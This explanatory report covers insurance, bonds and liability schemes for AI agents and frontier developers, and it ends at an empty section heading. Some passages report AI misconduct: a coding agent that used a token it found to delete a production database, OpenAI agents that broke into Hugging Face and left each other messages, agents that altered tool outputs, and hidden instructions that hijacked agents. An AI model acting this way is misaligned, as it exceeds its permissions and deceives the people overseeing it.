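Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require a structured report before settling a major claim. Investigators would reconstruct what the AI agent received, which tools it used and what it did. They would look for causes in the system's design, outside conditions and the agent's reasoning. They would also ask why the company deployed the agent for that job and whether managers had ignored warnings from earlier tests. To find out whether the underlying model was at fault, they could run the same prompts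 on it without the customer's software.

The policy has to require the necessary logs from the first day, because investigators can't recover what nobody recorded. Some evidence may be outside the policyholder's control. For example, if a hidden instruction on a web page misled the agent, the page's owner may have changed the page before anyone looks at it. Methods for reading a model's internal workings might eventually help, but the report describes them as impractical for this purpose in the near term.

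A liability insurer has conflicting interests in such a report. It wants to know what went wrong to price the next policy, but a finding of carelessness could help the victim win the current lawsuit, which the insurer is paying to defend. A surety has less of a conflict, because proof that the developer broke its promise also supports the surety's demand that the developer repay it.

Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Reports on near misses would arrive sooner, and developers have many more near misses than claims.

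Only some of these tools were in use when the report appeared:

| Tool | What Trout and colleagues propose | What existed in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Standard forms with questions about agents and the staff who manage them | Insurers' own forms, which differ from one another |
| Audits and tests | Regular testing, feeding a common scoring system | AIUC-1 and other standards, but no common scoring system |
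| Pricing | Premiums based on test results and measured use | Company size or revenue as the usual stand-in for use |
| Monitoring | Data from cloud companies and model providers | Similar arrangements in cyber insurance |
| Forensics | Structured reports before insurers settle major claims | Cyber investigators, and very few AI specialists |

### Whether an insurer makes a better auditor

Several American proposals would have private organisations, rather than a government agency, check frontier developers. The government would license these independent verification organisations, and developers would usually choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has approved a trial with up to five of these organisations.

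Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks this arrangement rewards leniency. A verifier that needs a developer's repeat business will grade leniently, and a developer can shop around for the most lenient verifier. The government could cancel the licences of lax verifiers, but it would need enough expertise to recognise bad technical work. The arrangement uses private verifiers because the government lacks that expertise.

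One proposal is to require developers to buy insurance and have the insurer do the checking. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the claims, and one that overestimates it loses the customer. The insurer could hire the experts a verifier would use, or hire the verifier itself, which would then answer to a company that loses money when the assessment is wrong.

Weil supports this with the history of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with fire insurers' backing. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and he thinks this still works because a toaster is most likely to burn the people who bought it. A frontier model can harm people who never bought anything from its developer, so customers put less pressure on the developer to choose a strict tester.

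(Weil is also one of the 37 authors of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. So is Bri Treece of Fathom, the non-profit organisation that drafted model legislation for the verifiers he criticises.)

The argument is persuasive for fairly common losses that the insurer can pay, but Weil accepts that it fails for extreme ones. Suppose an insurer has $20 billion and a developer has a 0.1 per cent annual chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $20 million, or 2 per cent of the expected harm, because it can't lose more than it has. The insurer is judgment-proof, like a developer with too few assets. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of catastrophic risks.

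Competition can also weaken an insurer's judgement well below that level. Suppose a policy has a 1 per cent annual chance of a $500 million claim, so the fair premium is $5 million. A lax insurer charges $3 million and wins the customer. It has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim and collecting $30 million, while stricter rivals earn nothing from that customer. Its managers may have retired before anyone learns that the price was too low. Trout and colleagues describe the same pressure in cyber insurance, where competition undermined insurers' ability to demand better security. They want reinsurers, which insure insurers, to impose minimum standards.

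Reinsurance also reduces how much of the insurer's own capital is at stake. Cyber insurers pass on about half of their premiums to reinsurers, along with a share of the losses. An AI insurer that kept only a tenth of the risk would have little more reason than a paid auditor to study that risk, unless the reinsurer required it to.

Insurers can also exclude a risk instead of studying it, and many have done this with AI. A compulsory insurance law could forbid certain exclusions, but insurers might then refuse to sell policies at all.

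Insurers may also lack the expertise to judge what they are told. In one survey, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought that their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, and underwriters may have picked better customers, though Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. Weil argues that insurers can hire specialists and charge more where evidence is limited. That seems feasible for a guarantor with five large customers, if it can compete with the developers for those specialists.

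An insurer's specialists would still need the developer's permission to see its models, and a developer could choose an insurer that asks for little access, just as it could choose a lenient verifier. Reinsurers or a regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum level of access that every insurer must obtain before selling a policy.

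## Bonds and cover for a single deployed agent

Guaranteeing one job by one AI agent is much easier than guaranteeing a developer's conduct as a whole. The guarantor knows how much money the agent will handle and can often find out within hours whether the job went well. Researchers proposed several such guarantees in 2026 and tested them on simulations, benchmarks and their own trial transactions, but not on paying customers.

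### The Agentic Risk Standard

In April 2026, *Quantifying Trust* presented the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding and releasing money while an agent does a job. Two of the paper's authors work for T54 Labs, the start-up that publishes the standard.

Under the standard, a job is "fee-only" if the customer risks nothing except the fee, as when an agent makes slides. The customer and the agent's side sign an agreement that states the task, the deadline and the test of success. The customer then pays the fee into escrow, where neither side can take it alone. Once the agent delivers the work, an evaluator checks it against the agreement, and the fee goes either to the agent's side or back to the customer.

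An underwriter becomes useful when the customer must hand over money before anyone can check the result. In the paper's example, a customer called Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars and agrees to a $2 fee, which goes into escrow as before. The $10 then follows a separate path:

1. The agent asks the underwriter to back the release of the $10.
2. The underwriter agrees, for a premium of 20 cents and $1 of collateral from the agent's side.
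3. Andy pays the premium, and the agent's side locks the $1 in a vault.
4. Andy or the underwriter approves the release, and the agent gets the $10. If a software assistant is acting for Andy, it must approve too.
5. The agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt as evidence.
6. The evaluator decides whether the exchange met the agreement. If it did, the agent's side gets its fee and collateral. If a covered failure occurred, the agent's side can forfeit the collateral, and Andy can claim his loss from the underwriter up to the policy's limit.

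If Andy won't pay the premium or the agent's side won't post the collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy accepts the whole risk himself.

The paper draws the line between the two kinds of job too simply. It says a customer who uses a tax-filing agent risks only the fee, but its introduction points out that a mistake on a tax return can lead to penalties and audits. Escrow would refund the fee, but the customer would still have to pay any penalty.

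### A $10,000 currency exchange

*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a similar job with $10,000 at risk. The other figures here are invented. The fee is $20, the deployer posts $1,000 of collateral, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the whole $10,000. The collateral pays for losses first, as it does in the paper's simulation, and the underwriter would cover the remaining $9,000. Its expected loss is therefore $9, and it charges $12.

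| | Customer | Deployer | Underwriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success** | Gets the Canadian dollars and pays $32 | Earns $20 and gets its collateral back | Keeps $12 |
| **Error:** the agent buys the wrong currency, and reversing the trade costs $600 | Gets back the fee and the $600, so loses only the $12 premium | Loses the fee and $600 of collateral | Keeps $12 |
| **Fraud:** the deployer has the agent send the $10,000 to an account it controls | Gets back the fee and the $10,000, so loses only the $12 premium | Forfeits $1,000 but keeps the $10,000 | Pays $9,000, having received $12 |

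The collateral gives the deployer a good reason to prevent errors, because the deployer bears the full $600. The collateral does little to deter fraud, which still earns the deployer $9,000. Collateral of $10,000 would remove that gain, but the deployer would then have to lock up as much money as it handles. The underwriter could instead require the deployer to sign an indemnity agreement, as a surety does, but the standard has no step for recovering more than the collateral.

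A customer who secretly owned the agent could steal his own $10,000, claim for the loss, and collect $9,000 of the underwriter's money. The underwriter therefore needs to know who is behind both sides of a job.

### What the simulation shows

*Quantifying Trust* tests the standard on 5,000 simulated jobs. Half involve less than about $55. On average 15 per cent fail, and each failure loses the whole sum. The underwriter asks for more collateral from agents that seem riskier. Owners nearly always post a small amount when asked, but post the full sum only 10 per cent of the time. When an owner refuses, half the customers go ahead without cover and the rest cancel. Customers want cover if their own rough estimate of the expected loss exceeds the premium.

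When the underwriter judged every risk correctly and added no profit margin, customers chose cover for 44.6 per cent of jobs, and their losses fell by 61 per cent. When the premium was doubled, they chose cover for only 12.6 per cent of jobs, and their losses fell by 24 per cent. In the worst case, the underwriter thought every job was safe and charged nothing for cover. Customers then chose it for 82 per cent of jobs, and the underwriter finished $67,483 in debt.

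The 61 per cent is less impressive than it sounds because the paper does not count premiums as a loss to customers. With no profit margin for the underwriter, customers as a group pay in about as much as it pays out. Their net gain comes from the forfeited collateral and from cancelling some jobs that would have failed.

Failures also fell by 12 to 23 per cent, depending on the premium, because owners of riskier agents refused the collateral more often and some of their customers cancelled. Collateral therefore screened out bad agents in the simulation. The simulation can't show whether collateral makes deployers more careful, because each agent's chance of failure is fixed before the underwriter sets the collateral. It also doesn't count what customers lose when they cancel a job that would have succeeded.

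The authors say they did not try to match real-world rates. The simulated customers follow a formula, so the results show little about whether real people would understand the terms or bother to claim. The simulation also leaves out fraudulent claims and assumes that its evaluator always learns the truth.

The simulated underwriter makes mistakes but is never dishonest, and it keeps paying claims even after it runs out of money. A real underwriter could collect premiums for a year and then disappear. The standard includes an optional vault for the underwriter's reserves. One author told Lichtenberg that protection under the standard is "deterministic, not probabilistic", but that would be true only if the vault were compulsory and held enough to pay every claim.

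### Collateral that a program forfeits

Some blockchains require participants to deposit money, called a stake, which they lose if they break the rules. *STAKESURE* (2024) observed that these systems destroy the forfeited money, and proposed using it to compensate victims. Two papers from 2026 apply a similar idea to AI agents.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the deployer makes promises that a computer can check, such as that an email agent will write only to listed addresses. The deployer locks up a reserve in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under fixed rules. Software logs the agent's actions and sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the log after each entry, so that later tampering would be detectable.

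A customer who suspects a breach files a claim with a small deposit. The deployer has three days to give the log to an independent verifier, and loses the dispute if it doesn't. If the log shows a breach, the customer receives a fixed sum, whatever the actual loss. The design assumes that the deployer installed the recording software honestly.

On three sets of test tasks, the system caught a breach in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. This would rise to 79.8 per cent with fuller logs, which would record a customer's consent as a separate entry rather than only as part of the conversation. With ordinary logs, the system caught over 90 per cent of successful attacks in which hidden instructions hijacked an agent, but less than 20 per cent of the runs in which customer service agents broke their employer's rules.

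The system also wrongly found breaches in 7.4 per cent of clean runs, even with the fuller logs. That could be a serious problem when real breaches are rare. If 10 jobs in 1,000 involved a breach, the system would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 73 of the other 990. Most customers with a clean job might never file a claim, but a fixed payout gives them a reason to try. Customers could also trick the agent into a breach. Hua and colleagues would still pay them, arguing that an agent should keep its promises whatever a customer types. This is a reasonable way to reward people for finding weaknesses, but it would make large payouts dangerous for the deployer.

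*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes repairing the damage first and paying only for what remains. If an agent deletes too many rows from a database, the system restores a backup, and the bond pays for any rows still missing and for the downtime, using a formula the parties agreed on beforehand. Either the agent's operator or an outside surety can post the bond.

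In tests on a simulated database, the blockchain bond cut uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. An escrow company holding the same money under the same rules would have achieved the same reduction. The blockchain is useful only if the parties can't agree on a company they trust to hold the money.

### An agent compared with a bonded employee

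A cashier covered by a fidelity bond still has good reasons not to steal. She could lose her job or go to prison, and the insurer can usually pursue her for the money after paying her employer. An AI agent has nothing to lose, and the law attributes its acts to its owners, as the actuary James Li notes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Collateral can change an agent's behaviour only if it gives the people who build or deploy the agent a reason to change it.

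*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents stake their reputations, because they begin with no assets and so have no credit. But an agent's owner can abandon a damaged reputation and start again under a new name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this choice in *Tempting the Agent*. A good reputation brings in more business, which is a reason to protect it, but it also leads customers to entrust the agent with more money to steal. A stake makes misconduct more expensive, though it also raises the cost of running an honest agent. The stake should therefore grow with the sums the agent handles, and the guarantor should know the owner's legal identity.

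The deployer can prevent some failures by limiting an agent's permissions, but only the developer can fix a fault in the underlying model. The developer may have little reason to do so when it is the deployer who forfeits collateral. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped their liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. If a deployer paid $5,000 a year for a model and forfeited $200,000 because of a fault in it, for example, the deployer could expect to recover at most $5,000 from the developer. The developer would lose more than that only if deployers moved to a competitor. Underwriters could encourage them to move by charging less to cover agents built on more reliable models.

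### Many copies of one agent

A fault in one copy of an agent is likely to be in all of them, whereas catching one cashier stealing probably gives an employer little reason to distrust the others. A fidelity-type policy that ends cover for an agent once a fault is discovered would therefore have to drop every copy with that fault, and the deployer might have to shut down its whole service.

Shared faults also change how much money the guarantor needs. In a hypothetical example, a guarantor bonds 1,000 copies of an agent for $1,000 each, and each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. Expected claims are $1,000 a year. If the copies fail independently, a $5,000 reserve would cover claims in all but about one year in 1,700. If they always fail together, claims reach $1 million about once in 1,000 years, and the same reserve would cover only five of the 1,000 bonds.

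The simulation in *Quantifying Trust* does not capture this danger because its jobs fail independently. Hua and colleagues let one reserve back any number of jobs. In their example, the reserve holds enough for ten payouts, and later claimants would wait until someone added money. They also acknowledge that a dishonest deployer could cause breaches in its own jobs and claim the reserve before its customers do.

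Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid the shortage by requiring the bond to cover everything the agents could owe at once. With all 1,000 copies at work, the deployer would have to lock up $1 million. If it could otherwise earn 5 per cent on that money, the bond would cost it $50,000 a year to secure $1,000 of expected claims. An underwriter could hold less by covering agents built on many models, but a few developers supply most of the market. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an executive at the insurance broker Aon similarly said that the insurance industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

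### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it encountered a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, in nine seconds.

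PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete data. Railway did not ask for confirmation and kept the backups in the same volume, so the deletion removed them too. Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered.

Cyber insurance might not have covered this incident. Infosecurity Magazine points out that insurers usually write cyber policies with an intruder in mind. Here the token was valid and nobody had broken in. PocketOS could have argued that the agent's access was unauthorised because nobody had asked it to delete anything. An insurer could have replied that PocketOS let the agent work on its systems and left the token where the agent could find it. A policy that also covered accidental system failures would have been more likely to pay.

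The three schemes would have treated the deletion differently. The job involved no transfer of money, so PocketOS would probably have received only its fee back under the Agentic Risk Standard. Under the scheme that Hua and colleagues propose, the deployer could have promised that the agent would delete nothing without permission. That promise would fit the case well, provided that the log identified the deletion. If the agent had sent the request as a general-purpose command, the log would have recorded the command but not its effect. The deployer could promise to get approval for every such command, but someone would then have to read them all.

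The bond that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe would not have covered the deletion, because it covers only actions that the parties have listed in advance, each with a working method of repair. Trying to list deletions might have helped more than the bond, since someone would have had to check that a usable backup existed outside the volume.

It is also unclear who should have posted the collateral. Anthropic made the model, Cursor made the agent, Railway issued a token with too much power, and PocketOS stored it carelessly. A bond from Cursor would have spared PocketOS a dispute over blame, but Cursor would have paid for Railway's design as well as its own product's mistake, so it would probably have wanted the right to recover some of the money from Railway.

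Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. A guarantor should not treat such an explanation as proof. Hua and colleagues cite METR and Redwood Research's finding that agents in the Hugging Face break-in had altered what their tools returned in about 7 per cent of the transcripts reviewed. Evidence needs to come from records the agent can't change, such as the hosting company's logs.

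### Losses that suit these schemes

Posted collateral works best for losses that are small, have a known upper limit, and can be verified quickly. Hua and colleagues discuss an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which sent cryptocurrency worth about $450,000 to a stranger who had asked for about $320. If its operator had promised a $1,000 limit on each payment, the transaction record alone would have proved the breach.

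| Loss | Suitable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Payment over a limit or to an unlisted recipient | Yes | The payment record shows the amount and recipient |
| Deleted data with a separate backup | Yes | The parties can measure the cost of restoring it |
| Tax penalty | Mostly not | The mistake may not come to light for years |
| Leaked customer records | No | Nobody can undo the leak or limit its cost in advance |
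| Defamatory article | No | A program can't judge whether it is defamatory |

Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude irreversible transfers, but the Agentic Risk Standard was designed partly for jobs that could involve them. The standard seems right to include them, because if an agent sends $10,000 to a thief, the parties know exactly what the customer has lost, even if they can't get it back. The loss is harder to limit if the agent can also borrow money or use it to make further trades.

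A simple promise can also fail to cover misconduct that nobody expected. Hua and colleagues note that a list of permitted destinations would not have caught OpenAI's agents leaving messages for one another in the service that supplied their software packages, because the service would have been on the list. To cover this, OpenAI would have had to promise that the agents would only read from the service.

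All three schemes pay the customer or another party that signed up before the agent started work. Hugging Face had no agreement covering the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems, so it could not have claimed under any of these schemes.

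## The cover developers can buy today, and proposals for larger losses

Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the break-in, as any stranger harmed by a model can sue its developer. In late 2026 it is often unclear whether a developer's liability insurance covers claims for harm done by AI.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

The broker Aon thinks that ordinary business policies that neither mention nor exclude AI cover more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk, according to Hindustan Times. Insurers call this silent cover. For example, if an AI-controlled forklift crushed a visitor's foot in a warehouse, the insurer would probably pay under a general liability policy, which covers accidental injuries, even though it set the premium without asking about AI.

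But the warehouse can't count on that. According to an article in the National Law Review, insurers will probably dispute whether harm caused by an AI system counts as an accident, as general liability policies require. They may also argue that a firm relying on AI output was not exercising professional judgement, and so can't claim on its professional liability policy.

Insurers have started to remove silent cover. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for American insurers, and its exclusions for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. A narrower one removes cover only for defamation and similar wrongs, and another applies to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work. Verisk is considering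 further exclusions for AI agents.

Bloomberg Law cites a review of state records that found 2,369 generative-AI exclusions filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. That figure probably overstates insurers' retreat from covering AI. Insurers file state by state, so 48 insurers each filing one exclusion in all 49 states would produce about as many. Insurers also don't have to use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, says it adopts the standard forms automatically.

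Insurers that want to use the exclusions will mostly be able to. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites news that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests by April 2026. Some of the wording is very broad. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved.

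Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposed the exclusions in October 2026. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes the exclusions. This puts some pressure on insurers because Marsh places so much business, but only while other insurers are willing to take the clients.

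### How much a frontier developer can buy

A few insurers sell policies that cover AI explicitly. The insurer CFC added such cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and CSIS puts the top of this specialist market at $25 million to $50 million per customer. By October 2025, OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

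Developers also hold the usual corporate insurance policies, but their total cover is small compared with the claims they could face. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He has an interest in saying so, and he did not say what price they would pay.

CSIS describes why insurers are reluctant to cover AI. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, rated generative AI on nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. It failed three outright, including those for the largest possible loss and for how much more the customer knows than the insurer. Past losses also vary too much to suggest a typical claim, from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed over a chatbot's mistake to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay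 to settle a copyright case.

A developer can instead insure itself through a captive, an insurer owned by the one company it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their technology risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered doing so. A captive may hold money for claims when the developer would otherwise have spent it. But unless the captive buys reinsurance from outside insurers, all of that money is the developer's own, and nobody independent has examined the risk.

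### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic filed the registration statement for its share sale on 26 October 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. In a passage quoted in another National Law Review article, the company warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It added that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

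Jay Ritter, a finance professor, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies preparing to sell shares commonly publish long lists of risks. The warning therefore doesn't show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe, or that it has asked for such cover and been refused. But it is consistent with what brokers and insurers say.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that, according to the filing, insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement and the cost of insuring directors and officers is rising. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. A single failure could therefore leave it owing money to its business partners as well as to strangers.

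### A $50 billion loss and the law of liability

To compare the proposals for larger losses, suppose that criminals use a developer's model to black out several American states for two weeks, causing $50 billion of harm, and that the developer can raise $20 billion. Figures in this example are invented unless a source is named. If a court ordered the developer to pay for all of the harm, its $20 billion and a $300 million insurance policy would leave victims $29.7 billion short.

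A liability insurer pays victims only what its policyholder legally owes them, and a court might not order the developer to pay anything. If the developer had taken reasonable care, the victims might lose their case, and the insurer would pay only the developer's lawyers, however large the policy. American courts are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales during a blackout.

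*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The bill would make a frontier developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm that its model causes, so claimants would not have to prove carelessness. Harm is catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, destroys at least $1 billion of property or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The blackout would qualify as a disruption, but ordinary law would apply to an attack that killed 90 people and stayed below the other thresholds.

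If several frontier developers contributed to the model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed. Businesses that only deploy the model would be exempt from the new liability, and a developer couldn't require them by contract to reimburse it. A developer that published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified versions.

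The Institute's summary mentions no duty to carry insurance. The developer in the example would owe $50 billion under the bill but could still pay only $20 billion. The proposals below are meant to cover the remaining $30 billion, but most would provide money only if a court had first held the developer liable.

They also differ in how they would affect the developer before a blackout. Suppose the blackout has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and a precaution costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution is worth $250 million a year to society but only $100 million to a developer that can't lose more than $20 billion. An uninsured developer would therefore skip it.

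### A narrow mandate and a developers' mutual

Trout would require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophes such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Policies would have limits of about $2 billion or more, and insurers could not exclude the named risks. Developers could not insure themselves through their own captive insurers, and only insurers with strong financial ratings would be accepted. After the blackout, the insurer would pay $2 billion and the developer $20 billion, leaving $28 billion unpaid.

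He compares this with a broader and weaker mandate, under which many AI companies would need perhaps $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the richest developers would use captive insurers. The victims of the blackout would gain little or nothing.

The narrow mandate would work only if someone sold the cover it requires. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He expects nobody to offer much more than $500 million. He therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government would threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool through which ordinary insurers would have to offer the cover. The association would probably charge more and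 do less to prevent accidents than a mutual, which returns its surplus to its members.

Members of a new mutual would have to put in capital at the start, because premiums would not cover a full payout at first. If five developers each paid 10 per cent of a $2 billion limit, or $200 million a year, the mutual would collect $1 billion a year and need two years without a claim to save enough for one full payout. Trout and colleagues want such a mutual to use the expertise of ordinary insurers and reinsurers, but do not expect them to supply most of the money. The developers could probably afford to fund it. Anthropic alone reported $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026, although it also reported a large loss.

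Premiums would do little to make the developer more careful. Even if the mutual could see the precaution and priced it perfectly, halving the risk would cut the premium on $2 billion of cover by only $10 million a year. That would bring the developer's total saving from the precaution to $110 million, which is less than its $200 million cost. The mutual would have to rely on conditions, such as refusing to cover a developer that skipped the precaution. If the law required cover, a developer refused it could not operate legally.

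Members would have a reason to impose such conditions because they would be paying for each other's accidents. But they are also competitors, and could use the conditions to delay a rival's product or agree to keep them lax for everyone. Trout suggests that developers lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do. This would give the mutual expertise it badly needs, but it would also let those engineers see their rivals' secrets. A developer that was refused cover would need someone independent to appeal to.

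### Compulsory cover for what insurers can pay

Weil would also require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, but it would cover all the harm that private capital can realistically pay for, not only catastrophes. Weil would add this requirement to the FRONTIER Act, the bill on licensed verifiers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance, modelled on that for nuclear power.

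He leaves the amount of cover to the government. If the government required $10 billion, the insurer would pay $10 billion after the blackout and the developer would pay $20 billion, leaving $20 billion unpaid. The precaution would then save the developer up to $150 million a year, including $50 million in premiums. It would pay for itself only if the required cover reached $20 billion.

Even $10 billion of cover is 20 times the most that Trout expects anyone to sell. Weil points out that an industry raising tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford insurance. But even if developers can afford the premiums, insurers may not be willing to risk $10 billion on one customer.

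Weil expects insurers to charge more when a developer's risk is hard to judge, and this could change behaviour more than the discount for the precaution would. Suppose an insurer thinks the annual chance of the blackout is between 0.5 and 3 per cent and prices the cover at 3 per cent to be safe. The premium on $10 billion of cover would be $300 million a year. If the developer gave the insurer more access and this convinced it that the chance was 1 per cent, the premium would fall to $100 million, saving the developer $200 million a year.

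Weil would have courts award punitive damages after near misses to account for harm too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose the attack on the grid fails by luck and does $20 million of damage, and a court finds that the same lapse would cause the $50 billion blackout one time in 100. If the blackout happened, $30 billion of the harm would go unpaid. Adding about $300 million to the damages in each of the other 99 cases would cover that shortfall, so the developer would expect to pay for all the harm it risked.

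A court would have to estimate the one-in-100 figure from little evidence. The idea may also conflict with Weil's own insurance requirement. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or barring punitive damages would make liability easier to insure, because insurers dislike awards they can't predict. Expanding punitive damages gives developers a stronger reason to take care but may reduce the number of willing insurers.

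### Catastrophe bonds

Investors have far more money than insurers do. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that developers tap that money by issuing catastrophe bonds. A developer would set up a separate company to hold the investors' money in safe assets, and would pay them a yearly sum, called a coupon, for taking the risk.

Reti and Weil estimate that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year on average. Because the risk is so uncertain, they would want that 2 per cent back plus another four to six times as much, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 per cent:

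2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The 2 per cent figure is their guess, though, and they chose $10 million because developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety and compliance.

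After the blackout, the investors would pay at most $500 million, or 1 per cent of the $50 billion loss. The developer would pay its $20 billion, leaving victims $29.5 billion short. Bonds large enough to cover the full $30 billion beyond the developer's share would cost $3 billion to $4.2 billion a year at the same coupons.

The trigger could be a court judgment, a measured event or the total AI losses across the industry. A judgment is accurate but could take years. A measured event, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources, is quicker to establish, but it must reliably indicate a catastrophe. An industry total avoids arguments about which developer was to blame, so it does less to punish a careless one.

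Reti and Weil suggest a combination: a technical failure would move the investors' money into escrow, and a court would later decide whether to release it. In the blackout, investigators might establish the failure within weeks. That would secure the money, but victims would still have to wait for the trial, and the bond would pay them nothing if the developer was found not liable. A bond triggered by the event alone could pay without a finding of liability. It would have to be written to pay the victims, because a bond normally pays the company that arranged it.

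To encourage care, Reti and Weil would tie each developer's coupon to an independent safety index. The effect would be small at first. If the index could move a developer's coupon between 10 and 14 per cent, and its share of the bonds was $100 million, a perfect score would save it $4 million a year compared with the worst score, too little to justify a precaution that cost $200 million. The index might matter more than the savings, because developers would have to publish safety information and accept outside audits to get a score, and customers and regulators could use the score too.

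A serious AI accident would probably lower the price of technology shares, so investors could lose money on the bonds just as the rest of their portfolios fell. Reti and Weil reply that investors could offset this by betting against those shares. They add that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators assume.

It might only mean that investors could not judge the danger. Trout and colleagues are doubtful for this reason, since developers know much more about their models than investors do and someone still has to do the expensive work of assessing the risk. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance cover.

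### Shared residual liability

Rival developers could supply the missing $30 billion instead. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible developer can pay, the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. He modelled this on the state funds through which American insurers cover claims against a failed insurer.

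The responsible developer would pay $20 billion after the blackout, and its rivals would divide the remaining $30 billion according to how risky each was. A rival with a 40 per cent share of that remainder would owe $12 billion. Victims would be paid in full if the rivals had the money. The rivals might not have it, because a disaster that turned the public against AI could hurt all of them at once.

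Rivals would have good reason to watch each other. The precaution would still save the developer only $100 million a year, but it would save the other four $150 million between them. They could contribute $100 million towards its cost, and all five would come out ahead or even. Agreeing on how to split that contribution would be harder, since each of the four would rather the others paid. Friedman suggests safety agreements between developers, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary.

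He would estimate each developer's riskiness from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. These mostly measure how big a developer is, so a careful large company could owe more than a reckless small one, and extra testing would not reduce its share. To reward care, the formula would need a measure closer to an inspection result.

Under the scheme, the developer responsible for a loss still has an incentive to prevent it, because it must spend everything it has before its rivals pay. Friedman worries that this could bankrupt a company about to make a safety breakthrough, or hand its staff and technology to less scrupulous owners. He considers having the rivals pay earlier, as a loan to the company. Such loans would need careful limits, since every developer could argue that its survival mattered.

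### A government backstop

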